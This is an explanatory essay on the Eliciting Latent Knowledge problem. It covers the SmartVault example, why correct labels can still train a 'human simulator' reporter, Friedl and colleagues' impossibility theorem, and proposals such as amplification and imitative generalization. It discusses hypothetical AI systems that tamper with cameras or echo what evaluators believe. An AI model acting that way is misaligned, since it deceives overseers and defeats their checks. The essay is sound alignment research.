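The number of possible rules also grows quickly with the number of variables. With n true-or-false variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of values, and each can have either answer, so ten variables allow 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. Labelling a new combination eliminates half of the remaining rules, so it takes all 1,024 labels to leave only one. Learning methods need far fewer labels because they favour some rules over others, but this preference then determines how the reporter answers in unlabelled cases. Friedl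 and colleagues prove a related limit. If feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour, no training strategy using it is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct.

Some theorems are more encouraging. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) considers observations sorted into classes that involve different hidden concepts. It proves that comparing two classes is enough to separate the concepts unique to each from the rest. If the classes are diverse enough, all the concepts that depend on class can be identified, apart from trivial ambiguities, with no assumption about the form of the relationships between concepts and observations. In this field, the trivial ambiguities usually include the order of the variables, so the theorem alone would not show which of two recovered variables to call "diamond". We could use the classes to name the variables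 if one class contained only scenes with tampering and another only scenes without it. But people can't reliably sort the vault's footage this way, because footage of the best tampering looks the same as footage without any.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives a linear relationship between a model's internal representations and the hidden variables behind its data. Researchers can test this relationship directly in a simulation, where they know those variables, but not in a large language model, because nobody knows the variables' true values for real text. The paper therefore tests a consequence of its theorem on 27 counterfactual pairs, in which two expressions differ in a single yes-or-no concept. This evidence is indirect, and such pairs are difficult even for human annotators to construct. A person who writes one must also know which concept changes, which is possible for a change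 of grammatical form but not for tampering that nobody has thought of.

Experiments inside a network may not single out one explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that small trained networks contain many different circuits, or parts of the network, that each account perfectly for the network's behaviour. Any one circuit also has several valid interpretations. Some of these explanations describe the algorithm in incompatible ways, but all pass the strict causal tests that interpretability researchers use. These networks are much simpler than a language model, and a network that performs many tasks at once might have fewer rival explanations. Still, the result undermines the hope that enough intervention inside a model must eventually reveal what its variables mean.

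### When a model counts as knowing the answer

In the two-variable case, one variable tracks the diamond by construction. With a real model, someone first has to argue that the model knows the answer at all. Christiano and colleagues set out their informal tests for this as seven criteria. Suppose a model gives answer A to question Q when another answer, A′, would have been better. They would take it as strong evidence that the model knew better if all of these conditions held:

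1. Q is plainly about something in the real world, Z, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
2. A and A′ are very different. If they are estimates, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty.
3. Z has effects that people can observe and roughly understand.
4. The model understands everything relevant about how people use the words. It would also answer correctly where people could estimate Z for themselves, if this reduced its training loss.
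5. Z matters to the task the model trains on, so that the best output would have been different if Z had been different.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model achieves a lower loss because of this.
7. In this particular case, the same feature helps the model's output score much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would in a world where A was the better answer.

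The cipher fails the sixth condition, because nothing in the model's computation tracks the hidden message. The seventh is easier to apply to some questions about the vault than to others. Suppose the diamond is gone, the camera shows a stored picture of it, and the model correctly forecasts that picture. If the reporter says that nobody has tampered with the camera, the condition clearly holds, because an untouched camera would have shown an empty room and the forecast would have been wrong. If it says that the diamond is present, the condition doesn't obviously hold, because the camera would have shown a diamond in either case. An overseer therefore has good reason to ask about the camera as well as the diamond.

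Christiano and colleagues do not expect a formal definition of knowledge until somebody solves the problem. A model might know something without meeting all these conditions, or someone might construct a case that meets them all where the model intuitively doesn't know. People would have to argue about such cases and use their judgement, but the existing proposals already fail in cases where there is little doubt.

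The vault's owner also can't use the criteria to find out what her predictor knows. To confirm that a feature tracks Z, someone needs to know Z in a good range of cases. Researchers who invent a counterexample know Z because they decide what happens in it, but the owner doesn't have this information.

### The code that runs the world

Even if a computation comes without an explanation of its meaning, people might discover the meaning by studying it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns the result into video, so that people can watch themselves walking around and talking. Working out the simulation's rules by ordinary science might have taken civilization tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch the code run step by step and compare it with the video might learn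 to read it in a few years. The hope is that the true correspondence between the code and everyday life would be obvious once someone found it.

An appendix to the paper describes a miniature universe that illustrates what this could be like. It runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The people of this universe see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects. One object, D, has size 5 and moves diagonally.

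If someone gave these people the rules, they could calculate the next state of any small region by hand, though the rules contain nothing about D. After watching the cells for a while, they would probably notice a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps, and would have little doubt that this was D. They would find it harder to decide which patterns count as "Active", their catch-all term for objects that grow and shrink in ways that seem random to them.

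If people could quickly recognize the right correspondence, they might be able to use this ability to define a loss for training a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would establish that a correspondence was correct for any Bayes net, rather than just expect that people would recognize it. They don't expect to have time to carry out the procedure, but they want to be convinced that a team of people, or a large enough arrangement of AI assistants, could do so if it had the time.

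This demand follows from their worst-case standard, but it also has a more ordinary justification. A sense of recognition is good evidence only if wrong correspondences don't produce it too. In the two-variable case, someone who took "u or v" to mean "diamond present" would find that it agreed with all the footage and with every label except one from a successful theft. That interpretation might well feel right. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar concern about interpretability research. When a human concept is a very complicated function of a model's internals, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure people are looking for.

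Christiano and colleagues have an intuition about what makes a translation correct. The predictor and the person both forecast well, presumably because both of their models correspond to reality in some way. A correct translation would connect the predictor's variables to the things they represent, and those things to the person's concepts. But people can't inspect reality independently of every model of it, so this intuition doesn't provide a test. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people who receive the predictor's entire model still face the original problem of translating it.

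## Why correct training answers do not settle what the reporter has learned

A reporter can answer every training question correctly and still be a human simulator. The diamond and camera example is too imprecise to calculate exactly what each reporter would answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore repeat the argument in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. In their version, the grid's inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in each block.

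### Two reporters in the Game of Life

Each block is 1,000 by 1,000 cells. The predictor has learned the rules of the grid, and it starts with a probability for every possible history, meaning the state of every cell at every step. When it receives counts, it discards the histories that would have produced different counts and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It forecasts later counts from the histories it has kept.

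The inhabitants reason in the same way, but their histories are about objects. Besides D, the diagonally moving object of size 5, they know a still object of size 4 and one of size 13 that moves along the rows or columns. They also have rules of thumb about where objects come from, such as that an "Active" region emits a D on 2 per cent of steps. They discard the object histories that don't fit the counts and use the rest to answer questions.

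Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D is at a given place at a given time. The direct translator works like this:

1. Look up the pattern of cells that corresponds to D.
2. Check each cell history the predictor has kept for that pattern at that place and time.
3. Add up the probabilities of the histories that contain it.

The human simulator uses the same cell histories differently:

1. For each history, work out the counts that people would see.
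2. Run the people's own inference on those counts to find how likely they would think a D is at that place and time.
3. Average the results, weighting each by the predictor's probability for the history.

In symbols, with P(c) for the predictor's probability of cell history c and H for the probability that people would give, the two answers are:

direct translator: Σ P(c) × (1 if c contains D's pattern there, otherwise 0)

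human simulator: Σ P(c) × H(D is there, given the counts in c)

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the answers can be. An Active region has died down, and the count in its block has stayed at 5 for the last few hundred steps of the recording. The cause could be a glider (the usual name for D's pattern of cells) crossing the block, or a "boat", an arrangement of five live cells that never moves. The predictor can calculate which earlier arrangements of cells would explain all the counts so far, and it gives the glider 10 per cent and the boat 90 per cent. People don't know the rules, but in their experience a lone 5 has usually turned out to be a D, so they give D 80 per cent.

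Now someone asks whether there is a D in the block. The histories that contain a glider have a total probability of 0.10, so the direct translator answers 10 per cent. Every remaining history, with or without a glider, produces the same counts, so the human simulator gets 0.80 from each and answers 80 per cent. There has been no tampering, and the answers differ only because the predictor uses rules that people don't know.

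The difference disappears in longer recordings. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so it leaves the block within about 4,000 steps. If the five cells appear in a neighbouring block, the predictor keeps only the glider histories, and people can tell that something of size 5 has moved. Both reporters then answer close to 100 per cent. If the count is still 5 after 5,000 steps, only the boat histories remain, people conclude that the object is not a D, and both reporters answer close to zero. If trainers use only recordings like these, all their labels will be correct, and both reporters will match every label.

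The difference matters again when a planner relies on the answers. Suppose people want a D, and one plan is certain to leave a boat, which they will see only as a short run of fives. Another plan has a 70 per cent chance of producing a glider that soon crosses into the next block, and otherwise produces nothing. With the human simulator, the boat plan scores 80 per cent and the glider plan 70, so the planner makes a boat. The direct translator would give the boat plan a score of zero, so the planner would choose the glider plan.

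### When the labels are wrong

If the trainers also ask people about the short recordings, training will favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 80 of every 100 such blocks as containing a D, in line with their confidence, and a reporter's penalty for each label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that label. The direct translator's average penalty is about 1.86 and the human simulator's is about 0.50. If someone who could see the cells supplied the labels instead, and only 10 of every 100 blocks contained a glider, the average penalties would be about 0.33 for the direct translator and 1.47 for the human simulator.

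Any systematic error has this effect, because a reporter that copies people also copies their mistakes. Some writers consider this the core obstacle. Christiano and colleagues cite Yudkowsky, who seemed cautiously optimistic about handling it in current systems. But for a sufficiently powerful AI, he expected the best possible way of predicting the labels to use a model of the person who gives them.

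Christiano and colleagues give label errors a lower priority, partly because training could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels. They also argue that a method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would still produce it with a few errors. They add that nobody can say how many errors are tolerable until such a method exists. If an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples, they suggest that the error rate should be well below one in 10,000. At exactly that rate, with independent errors, the chance of at least one error in the set is about 63 per cent. A billion examples would require an error rate of around one in a billion.

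Christiano and colleagues think trainers could achieve such rates with care and several precautions. Trainers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. Nobody is confident about the short recordings, so neither reporter would be penalized for its answers there. This rule is hard to apply to probabilities, because a reporter that gave the diamond a 10 per cent chance of staying in the room has not clearly made a mistake if it stays. Christiano and colleagues therefore draw one possible outcome at a time from the predictor and ask the reporter for a plain statement about it. Trainers could also use an AI critic to point out ways a label might be wrong, and drop the question if the person is no longer sure.

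Another precaution is to look for the few labels that have an unusually large influence on how the reporter answers confusing questions, then recheck or discard them. This is most useful when training would favor the direct translator if not for a handful of bad labels. If training would favor neither the direct translator nor the human simulator without those labels, removing them still leaves the two equally favored.

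### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

To distinguish a reporter that answers truthfully from one that predicts what an observer would say, trainers need correct labels for cases that an observer would get wrong. A trusted person could provide these by operating the vault, trying to fool the people watching, and then labeling the episode. For example, the vault's owner could stage a theft and record that the diamond was gone.

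Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a camera that has a hundred software vulnerabilities a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and plans an attack using number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. If each observer checks three vulnerabilities at random, 97 per cent will miss the attack. The operator labels this case as tampering, so a reporter that imitates a typical observer answers incorrectly. The direct translator answers correctly unless the operator has also fooled the predictor.

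This rules out a reporter that imitates a typical observer, but not one that imitates a very thorough observer. The operator chose number 9 by human reasoning and could explain the plan in terms any observer would understand. A reporter could therefore use the same human concepts and check all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to do it as well as it can. It would then be wrong only about attacks that the predictor fails to recognize. The direct translator gets those wrong too, so the operator's labels no longer favour either reporter.

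The thorough reporter fails when an attack depends on something no person understands. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the AI takes over the camera by exploiting a property of transistors that can corrupt memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The attack uses none of the hundred known vulnerabilities, so the thorough reporter finds nothing wrong. The direct translator reports the tampering because the predictor represents it. No human operator could have staged this attack for the training set, however many episodes it contained.

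### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about the problem of correct but insufficient labels. In their setting, an agent answers questions, and an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. The environment can vary, and developers can train on only some of its variants. In their weather example, one variant might have reports from a hotter country. An agent is robustly capable on a set of variants if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. An honest agent gives the most probable answer under its own model of the world. An evaluation simulator gives the evaluator's best guess, which generalises ARC's human simulator to evaluators that need not be people.

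Rewarding true answers is a natural way to encourage honest ones, but honest answers are not always true. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time is honest but mistaken when he repeats one of their wrong offside calls. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he believes they have taken bribes. When he overrules them, he is also honest but mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if it has enough information to settle the question and a sufficiently accurate model of the world. Reliable feedback could therefore reward such an agent for honesty wherever the evaluator can check the truth.

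The impossibility theorem concerns what happens outside the training variants. It assumes that the training reward follows the evaluator's best guesses, which are always right in the training variants but sometimes wrong in others. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

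The proof compares two goals, saying what is most probably true and saying what the evaluator will say. The evaluator is never wrong in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that understands the world correctly but always aims to agree with the evaluator therefore behaves optimally in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce this agent. In a variant where the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives the wrong answer even though its own model contains the right one. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. The labels are all correct, but they don't determine what the agent will say about code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

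Most of the result depends on the assumption that training does not favour any optimal agent over another. Real training methods do favour some networks, and developers could deliberately favour honest ones, for example by penalizing certain ways of computing an answer. The theorem also doesn't give a probability that training will go wrong. It is a careful version of ARC's argument about the two reporters, and it shows that avoiding the problem would require a reason for training to favour one optimal agent over another.

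A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If those mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. An engineer who always overlooks the same kind of memory error makes learnable mistakes. An engineer who mislabels 5 per cent of programs at random doesn't, because the correct answer is still the best prediction of each label. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its reward and the best behaviour depends on what the world is like. It applies only to agents that are exactly optimal. With the engineer who overlooks memory errors of one kind, an honest agent would lose reward only on programs containing them, so training that stopped slightly short of the optimum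 could still produce an honest agent.

Both theorems assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true model of the environment, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables in a language the agent and the developers share. Friedl and colleagues say that this sets ontology mismatch aside. If someone asked their agent about D, it would already have a variable for D, and honesty would only require it to report the most probable value. Even without a mismatch, training could still produce the evaluation simulator. They acknowledge that a mismatch makes it hard even to define an honest answer, because the agent's model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the question is about.

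### What clear cases settle if the translation is linear

Clear cases can settle unclear ones if developers know enough about the form of the translation. In the earlier example with two variables, u meant that the diamond was present and v that someone had tampered with the camera. Correct labels for every case except the successful theft left two possible rules, "u" and "u or v". Now write true as 1 and false as 0, and suppose the reporter has to compute its answer as a × u + b × v. On an ordinary day u is 1, v is 0 and the right answer is 1, so a = 1. When the diamond is present and someone has also tampered with the camera, the right answer is still 1, so a + b = 1 and b = 0. In a successful theft u is 0 and v is 1, so the reporter correctly answers 0, or no, even though nobody has labelled such a case.

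Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use similar algebra to find out when feedback from a mistaken evaluator still reveals what the evaluator wants. They describe each possible course of events ξ by a vector λ(ξ), which lists how strongly each feature that matters to the evaluator is present. The true value of ξ is the weighted sum ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩, where R lists how much the evaluator likes each feature. The evaluator sees only an observation o and believes that the features have strengths ε(o), so the rating is ⟨ε(o), R⟩. The ratings determine the value of every course of events if the following condition holds:

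for every possible ξ, λ(ξ) is a linear combination of the vectors ε(o)

If developers know nothing about R in advance, the condition is also necessary.

In one example, an evaluator cares about four features of a program: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She rates four programs and overlooks a vulnerability in one of them. That program's true feature vector is (1, 0, 0, 1), but she believes it is (0, 0, 0, 1). All four of her believed vectors start with a zero, so no combination of them gives the true one. Her ratings are therefore consistent with either liking or disliking vulnerabilities. If she also rates a program whose vulnerability she notices, the true vector becomes a combination of her believed vectors, and her values can be inferred from her ratings even though she is still wrong about the first program.

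The theorem assumes that developers know which features matter to the evaluator and what she believes when she sees each observation. It also assumes they know how strongly each feature is actually present in every course of events, which is much of what the vault's owner wants to find out. The value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of its features, and the main version of the theory also assumes that the evaluator can give exact numerical ratings.

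Lang and Forré relax some of this by letting another set of features stand in for the evaluator's own. In these stand-in features, λ̂ and ε̂ are the true and believed vectors. A linear ontology translation is a linear map Ψ from the stand-in features to hers, with Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ. It is belief-compatible if Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o) for every observation o as well. If a belief-compatible translation exists and the stand-in vectors meet the condition above, developers can infer what the evaluator values without knowing her features or the map. They still need the stand-in vectors, including those that represent her beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building these from a large pretrained model, which they describe as a preliminary proposal for others to test.

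Their theorem establishes what a person values rather than what the map Ψ is, but elementary algebra gives a similar condition for a reporter whose answer is a linear function of the predictor's features. Correct labels determine its answer in a new case exactly when the new case's vector is a linear combination of the labelled cases' vectors. In the two-variable example, the theft (0, 1) is the case (1, 1) minus the case (1, 0), so the labels determine the reporter's answer for the theft.

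Adding one more feature breaks the example. Let w be 1 when the camera shows a diamond and 0 when it doesn't. A real predictor would probably represent something like this, since it has to forecast the footage. With the features in the order u, v, w, the labelled cases are now (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The theft, (0, 1, 1), is not a linear combination of these vectors, because any such combination has equal first and last numbers. The linear rules "u" and "w" both match all the labels, but for the theft "u" gives no and "w" gives yes, which is also the answer a person who trusts the camera would give. Linearity therefore rules out the human simulator only when the predictor has no convenient feature for what people would conclude.

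### Training on graded levels of oversight

Models sometimes correct a teacher's scattered errors, but they tend to learn systematic ones, such as a habit of rewarding agreement. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) proposes adding a plain-language description of the evaluator and its flaws to each training example, so that the model can learn how its answers should depend on who is judging them. In deployment, developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training data, hoping the model will use its latent knowledge to satisfy that evaluator.

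One experiment used only politically biased training data. Harris and colleagues generated 3,240 pairs of prompts, with responses written from one of four editorial positions ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts labelled with the correct position, on prompts without labels, or on prompts with shuffled labels. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs, each approaching a topic from opposite political sides. When given the new label "UNBIASED", the model trained with correct labels was even-handed in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.8 per cent for the model trained without labels and 49.4 per cent for the one trained with shuffled labels.

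The shuffled labels show that extra words in the prompt don't explain the improvement. However, the original model, without fine-tuning, scored 82.0 per cent when told to be unbiased, so the method recovered a little under half of the score lost through biased training. The grader was also an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training responses, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

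The other experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to classify proposed answers to one-digit addition problems as right or wrong. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s stood for how easily the evaluator could be swayed, which the labels described. In training s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and in the test the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed. Averaged over nine runs, the model trained with correct labels accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent without labels and 47.6 per cent with shuffled ones. Its accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent without labels. The runs varied widely, and three of the nine kept the original model's sycophantic behaviour.

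The reward scheme made this test easier than it may seem. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer than by accepting it. If Harris and colleagues drew s uniformly, honest rejection earned more in about half of the training examples, and the model could identify that half from the labels. The test label continued a pattern that had already been rewarded in training. Without labels, accepting a wrong answer would have earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so the rewards gave the unlabelled model no incentive to improve.

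Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small proofs of concept. Neither involves an ontology mismatch or a fact that people couldn't check, since anyone can add two digits. In the SmartVault, trainers could attribute the answers in some episodes to an observer who knows three vulnerabilities and those in others to an observer who knows all hundred. They could then ask for the answers of an observer who is never wrong. The reporter might translate what the predictor represents, and so report the transistor attack. It might equally imitate a person who applies what people already know without error, and such a person would see nothing wrong with the camera.

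## Amplification: how far AI assistants can extend human understanding

Even an observer who makes no mistakes will miss the transistor attack, because nobody has the knowledge needed to recognize it. AI assistants might help people acquire that knowledge. The vault's owner could then stage such an attack herself and label it correctly. Amplification is a proposal for training assistants she could trust to help her learn this, through a process where people only have to judge steps small enough to follow.

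### How the loop works

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can demonstrate such a task well or take in enough of it to judge a system's performance. Trainers could reward something easier to measure, such as users' satisfaction ratings, but the system might then learn to manipulate users into rating it highly.

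Their method, iterated amplification, trains a model X with the help of a person H:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help. X answers it, and H uses the answer to choose the next subquestion.
2. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the answers into an answer to Q.
3. X trains on many questions paired with these combined answers, and so learns to give directly the answers that H could only reach with help.
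4. H works with the improved X on harder questions, and the loop repeats.

A second model learns to predict H's choices, so that a person doesn't have to work through every training question. At first X answers at random, but H can answer the simplest questions without help. X learns to copy those answers, and H can then build on them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M, and defines this form of amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

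One of the five toy tasks in the 2018 experiments shows how repeating the loop lets X answer harder questions. A fixed rule shuffles the numbers from 1 to 64, and the task is to say where a given number ends up after any number of shuffles up to 64. Suppose X can say where a number goes in one shuffle. H can find where 17 goes in two shuffles by asking X about 17 and then about the answer. Once X has learned to answer two-shuffle questions directly, H can combine two of them to cover four. Six rounds of doubling reach 64, and in each round H only has to turn one answer into the next question.

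Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used a hand-written program in place of the human, H. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. They point out that these results do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The subquestions also used the same terms as the original question, so the experiments tested dividing up work but not translating concepts.

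If all goes well, the final model approximates the answers of an enormous team of copies of H. With two subquestions per question and 30 levels, the team would have about a billion members at the bottom level. The model doesn't divide the work as the team would, and may find a faster way to solve the problem as a whole. This makes the method practical, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But people then can't follow how the model reached an answer, and rely on it because of how they trained the model.

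### Universality: knowing whatever the model knows

Even a large team of people may be unable to follow some kinds of reasoning that work. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer without this limitation. Roughly, the overseer should know everything that any slightly simpler computation knows.

The definition compares the overseer's beliefs, 𝔼¹, with the model's beliefs, 𝔼², from the standpoint of a third party whose own beliefs are 𝔼. Each of these gives an expected value for any quantity, including a quantity that is 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if it isn't. The overseer dominates the model if the following holds for every bounded quantity V and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs:

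𝔼[V | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[V] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

In other words, whatever the third party learns about how the overseer and the model disagree, she still expects the overseer's estimate to be right on average. In the earlier diamond example, the overseer put the chance of a theft at one in 900, while the predictor gave the diamond a 5 per cent chance of being in the room. Anyone who learned both figures and knew how good the predictor was would side with the predictor, so this overseer doesn't dominate it.

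No single overseer can dominate every possible model, so Christiano scales the overseer, A[C], with the computation C it judges. He calls the family of overseers universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. Ideally, A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C, and it may use C's internal workings as a hint. Whether A[C] dominates C depends on the third party, because an overseer can't dominate anything from her standpoint if it lacks facts that she knows. Dominance also gives her a reason not to expect C to deceive the overseer, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

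The definition needs a way to determine what C believes, since C may not answer questions honestly, or at all. Christiano counts any belief that a reasonable procedure would ascribe to C. For example, we could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves what it believes about the position. He admits that "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition. His main condition is that the procedure should not do the difficult reasoning itself.

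This condition causes a problem in the vault example. A procedure that translates the values of the predictor's units into a statement about the diamond might itself perform most of the difficult computation. Someone could then argue that the predictor has no belief about the diamond for the overseer to match, so on this reading an overseer could count as universal without knowing that the diamond is gone.

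The same difficulty arises in Christiano's example of a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the program seems to contain extensive beliefs about them, and Christiano assumes that some reasonable procedure would ascribe these beliefs to it. The overseer has to recover them from the simulated atoms. Christiano suggests searching for "bridging" hypotheses, which connect low-level facts to high-level ones, and accepting one that explains what the overseer already knows about Alice and Bob. He hopes this search is not much harder than the search that found the physics, because physics that explains everyday facts must already encode part of the connection. But two bridging hypotheses may explain the evidence equally well, as in the example with two variables and one camera.

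He finds it harder to see how an overseer could dominate reasoning that is alien to people. In his example, a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers. Among the tables that satisfy constraints set by the known facts, the program picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number computed from all the entries), then reads the forecast from one entry. An overseer could easily learn from experience that the forecasts are good. The other entries might contain accurate beliefs about many other things, but someone would have to discover what each row stands for and whether to trust it.

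Christiano thinks a sophisticated enough reasoner could probably do this. The right interpretation would explain both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts succeed, which might make it more plausible than two separate explanations. He calls the argument speculative. He was tentatively optimistic about overseeing AI systems that design other systems for reasons an overseer can learn, but much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

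### New labels for the vault

Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that amplification or a similar method can train assistants to investigate the world and honestly describe what they find, as far as their abilities and resources allow. By 2021, after spending some time studying the obstacles to such methods, Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if the methods worked.

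"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. AI assistants could do this much faster and on a larger scale. In the paper's example of a vault guarded by an AI, assistants might test the camera's components under millions of conditions, find one that corrupts its memory, and explain the effect to the operator in steps she can check. She could then use it to stage a theft and label the episode correctly.

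This would rule out a reporter that imitates a thorough observer with only today's knowledge, because each new discovery lets the operator stage and label more kinds of tampering. But a bad reporter would still match all her labels if it reasoned as well as it could from everything people have learned with their assistants' help. It gives wrong answers only when the predictor knows something that people and their assistants haven't discovered.

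### When gradient descent learns more cheaply than people can

The competitiveness requirement limits how much computation people can spend on such discoveries. Christiano and colleagues argue that people may then fall behind, because gradient descent and science acquire knowledge in different ways. Gradient descent keeps any small change that improves the forecasts, whereas scientists mostly make changes they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation.

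Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes proteins fold into. They suggest that training a more powerful successor might well cost far less than training a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and people might know little about those networks except that their predictions were good.

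Biologists can use such predictions without an explanation because they can check a predicted shape in the laboratory. The vault's owner has no such check on the diamond. Suppose, with invented figures, that training the predictor costs $100 million, the owner can afford another $10 million for assistants, and it would cost $300 million for the assistants to discover and explain the transistor effect. The predictor will then use the effect, but the owner won't learn about it. The reporter that relies on everything people have learned will match every label she can supply, but will fail on this attack.

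Christiano and colleagues call this counterexample plausible but leave open two possible replies. A builder might show that groups of people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent can learn, about as efficiently. Or the builder could ask about one method of inquiry after another. Each time, the breaker would have to answer that people could not learn the fact that way, and these answers might eventually contradict each other or what the predictor is supposed to know. In 2021 they did not see how a builder could make either reply work.

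People have learned some new ideas from superhuman systems, as when chess grandmasters studied concepts taken from AlphaZero, but this doesn't show that they could learn everything such a system knows, or learn it with little effort. Christiano's example of the table is one reason for doubt. There is an argument for why the method in that example should work, but people would have to find the argument as well as the method, and a version they could follow might be much longer than the method itself. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clean argument behind it. Without one, people could discover that a method works only by trying it, much as gradient descent does.

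### Searching for beliefs that people can use

If gradient descent is better at finding knowledge, people could use it to look for knowledge in a form they can apply themselves, a proposal called imitative generalization, or "learning the prior". According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano developed it because he thought neural networks start from the "wrong universal prior", meaning that before seeing any data, they weight explanations differently from how people would. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the aim as giving overseers access to all the model's knowledge, so that they can understand the consequences of its suggestions.

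Let z be a proposed addition to what people believe. It could be a sentence, a textbook or a very large body of rules and data. Let xᵢ be the start of a recording together with the actions taken, and yᵢ the rest of the footage. The method looks for the z that maximizes

log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The first term is the human prior, which measures how plausible people find z before they see the data. The second measures how well people who accept z would predict the footage. Asking people to try every possible z would take far too long, so a model learns to imitate the predictions that people with AI assistants would make after adopting a given z. A search then uses this model to find the best z. People use that z to operate the vault and label what happens, and the reporter trains on their labels.

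Imitative generalization fixes the previous failure because the search no longer depends on what people could discover by themselves. It also differs from training a predictor to explain its forecasts, since such a predictor could make a forecast one way and give an appealing explanation that describes another. In imitative generalization, people make the forecasts using z, so z can't lead to good forecasts unless it contains information they need.

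The prior is a weak point because people are bad at judging how probable a single complicated claim is, and z might contain millions of them. Splitting z among assistants doesn't fully solve this, because two parts that each look plausible may be implausible together. The problem is less severe if people only need to judge whether a small change makes z more or less plausible, which is easier than assigning a probability to all of z.

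### When the best explanation contains no diamonds

Christiano and colleagues hope that the best z would add to familiar concepts without changing them. It might explain transistors, for instance, while the words "diamond" and "robber" kept their meanings. In the worst case, the best z replaces all the familiar variables. People could use it to forecast footage but would not know how to use it to label anything else.

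The human prior should count against such a z, but enough data can outweigh it. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings in which the camera may or may not freeze, and that people who add nothing to their beliefs give the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 each time. Adding a rule about transistors raises this to 0.9, and people give the rule a prior probability of 10⁻⁶. Adding a huge table of unnamed variables raises it to 0.99, but the table's prior probability is only 10⁻²². The scores, in natural logarithms, are as follows.

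| Addition z | Log prior | Log-likelihood, 1,000 recordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −693.1 | −693.1 |
| Rule about transistors | −13.8 | −105.4 | −119.2 |
| Table of unnamed variables | −50.7 | −10.1 | −60.7 |

The table scores higher, but with only 100 recordings the rule would have scored higher, at about −24 to the table's −52. The penalty for the table's implausibility applies only once, while the advantage of its better forecasts grows with every recording. In this example, the table overtakes the rule after about 390 recordings. A realistic set of opaque variables would have a far lower prior, but developers would also have far more data.

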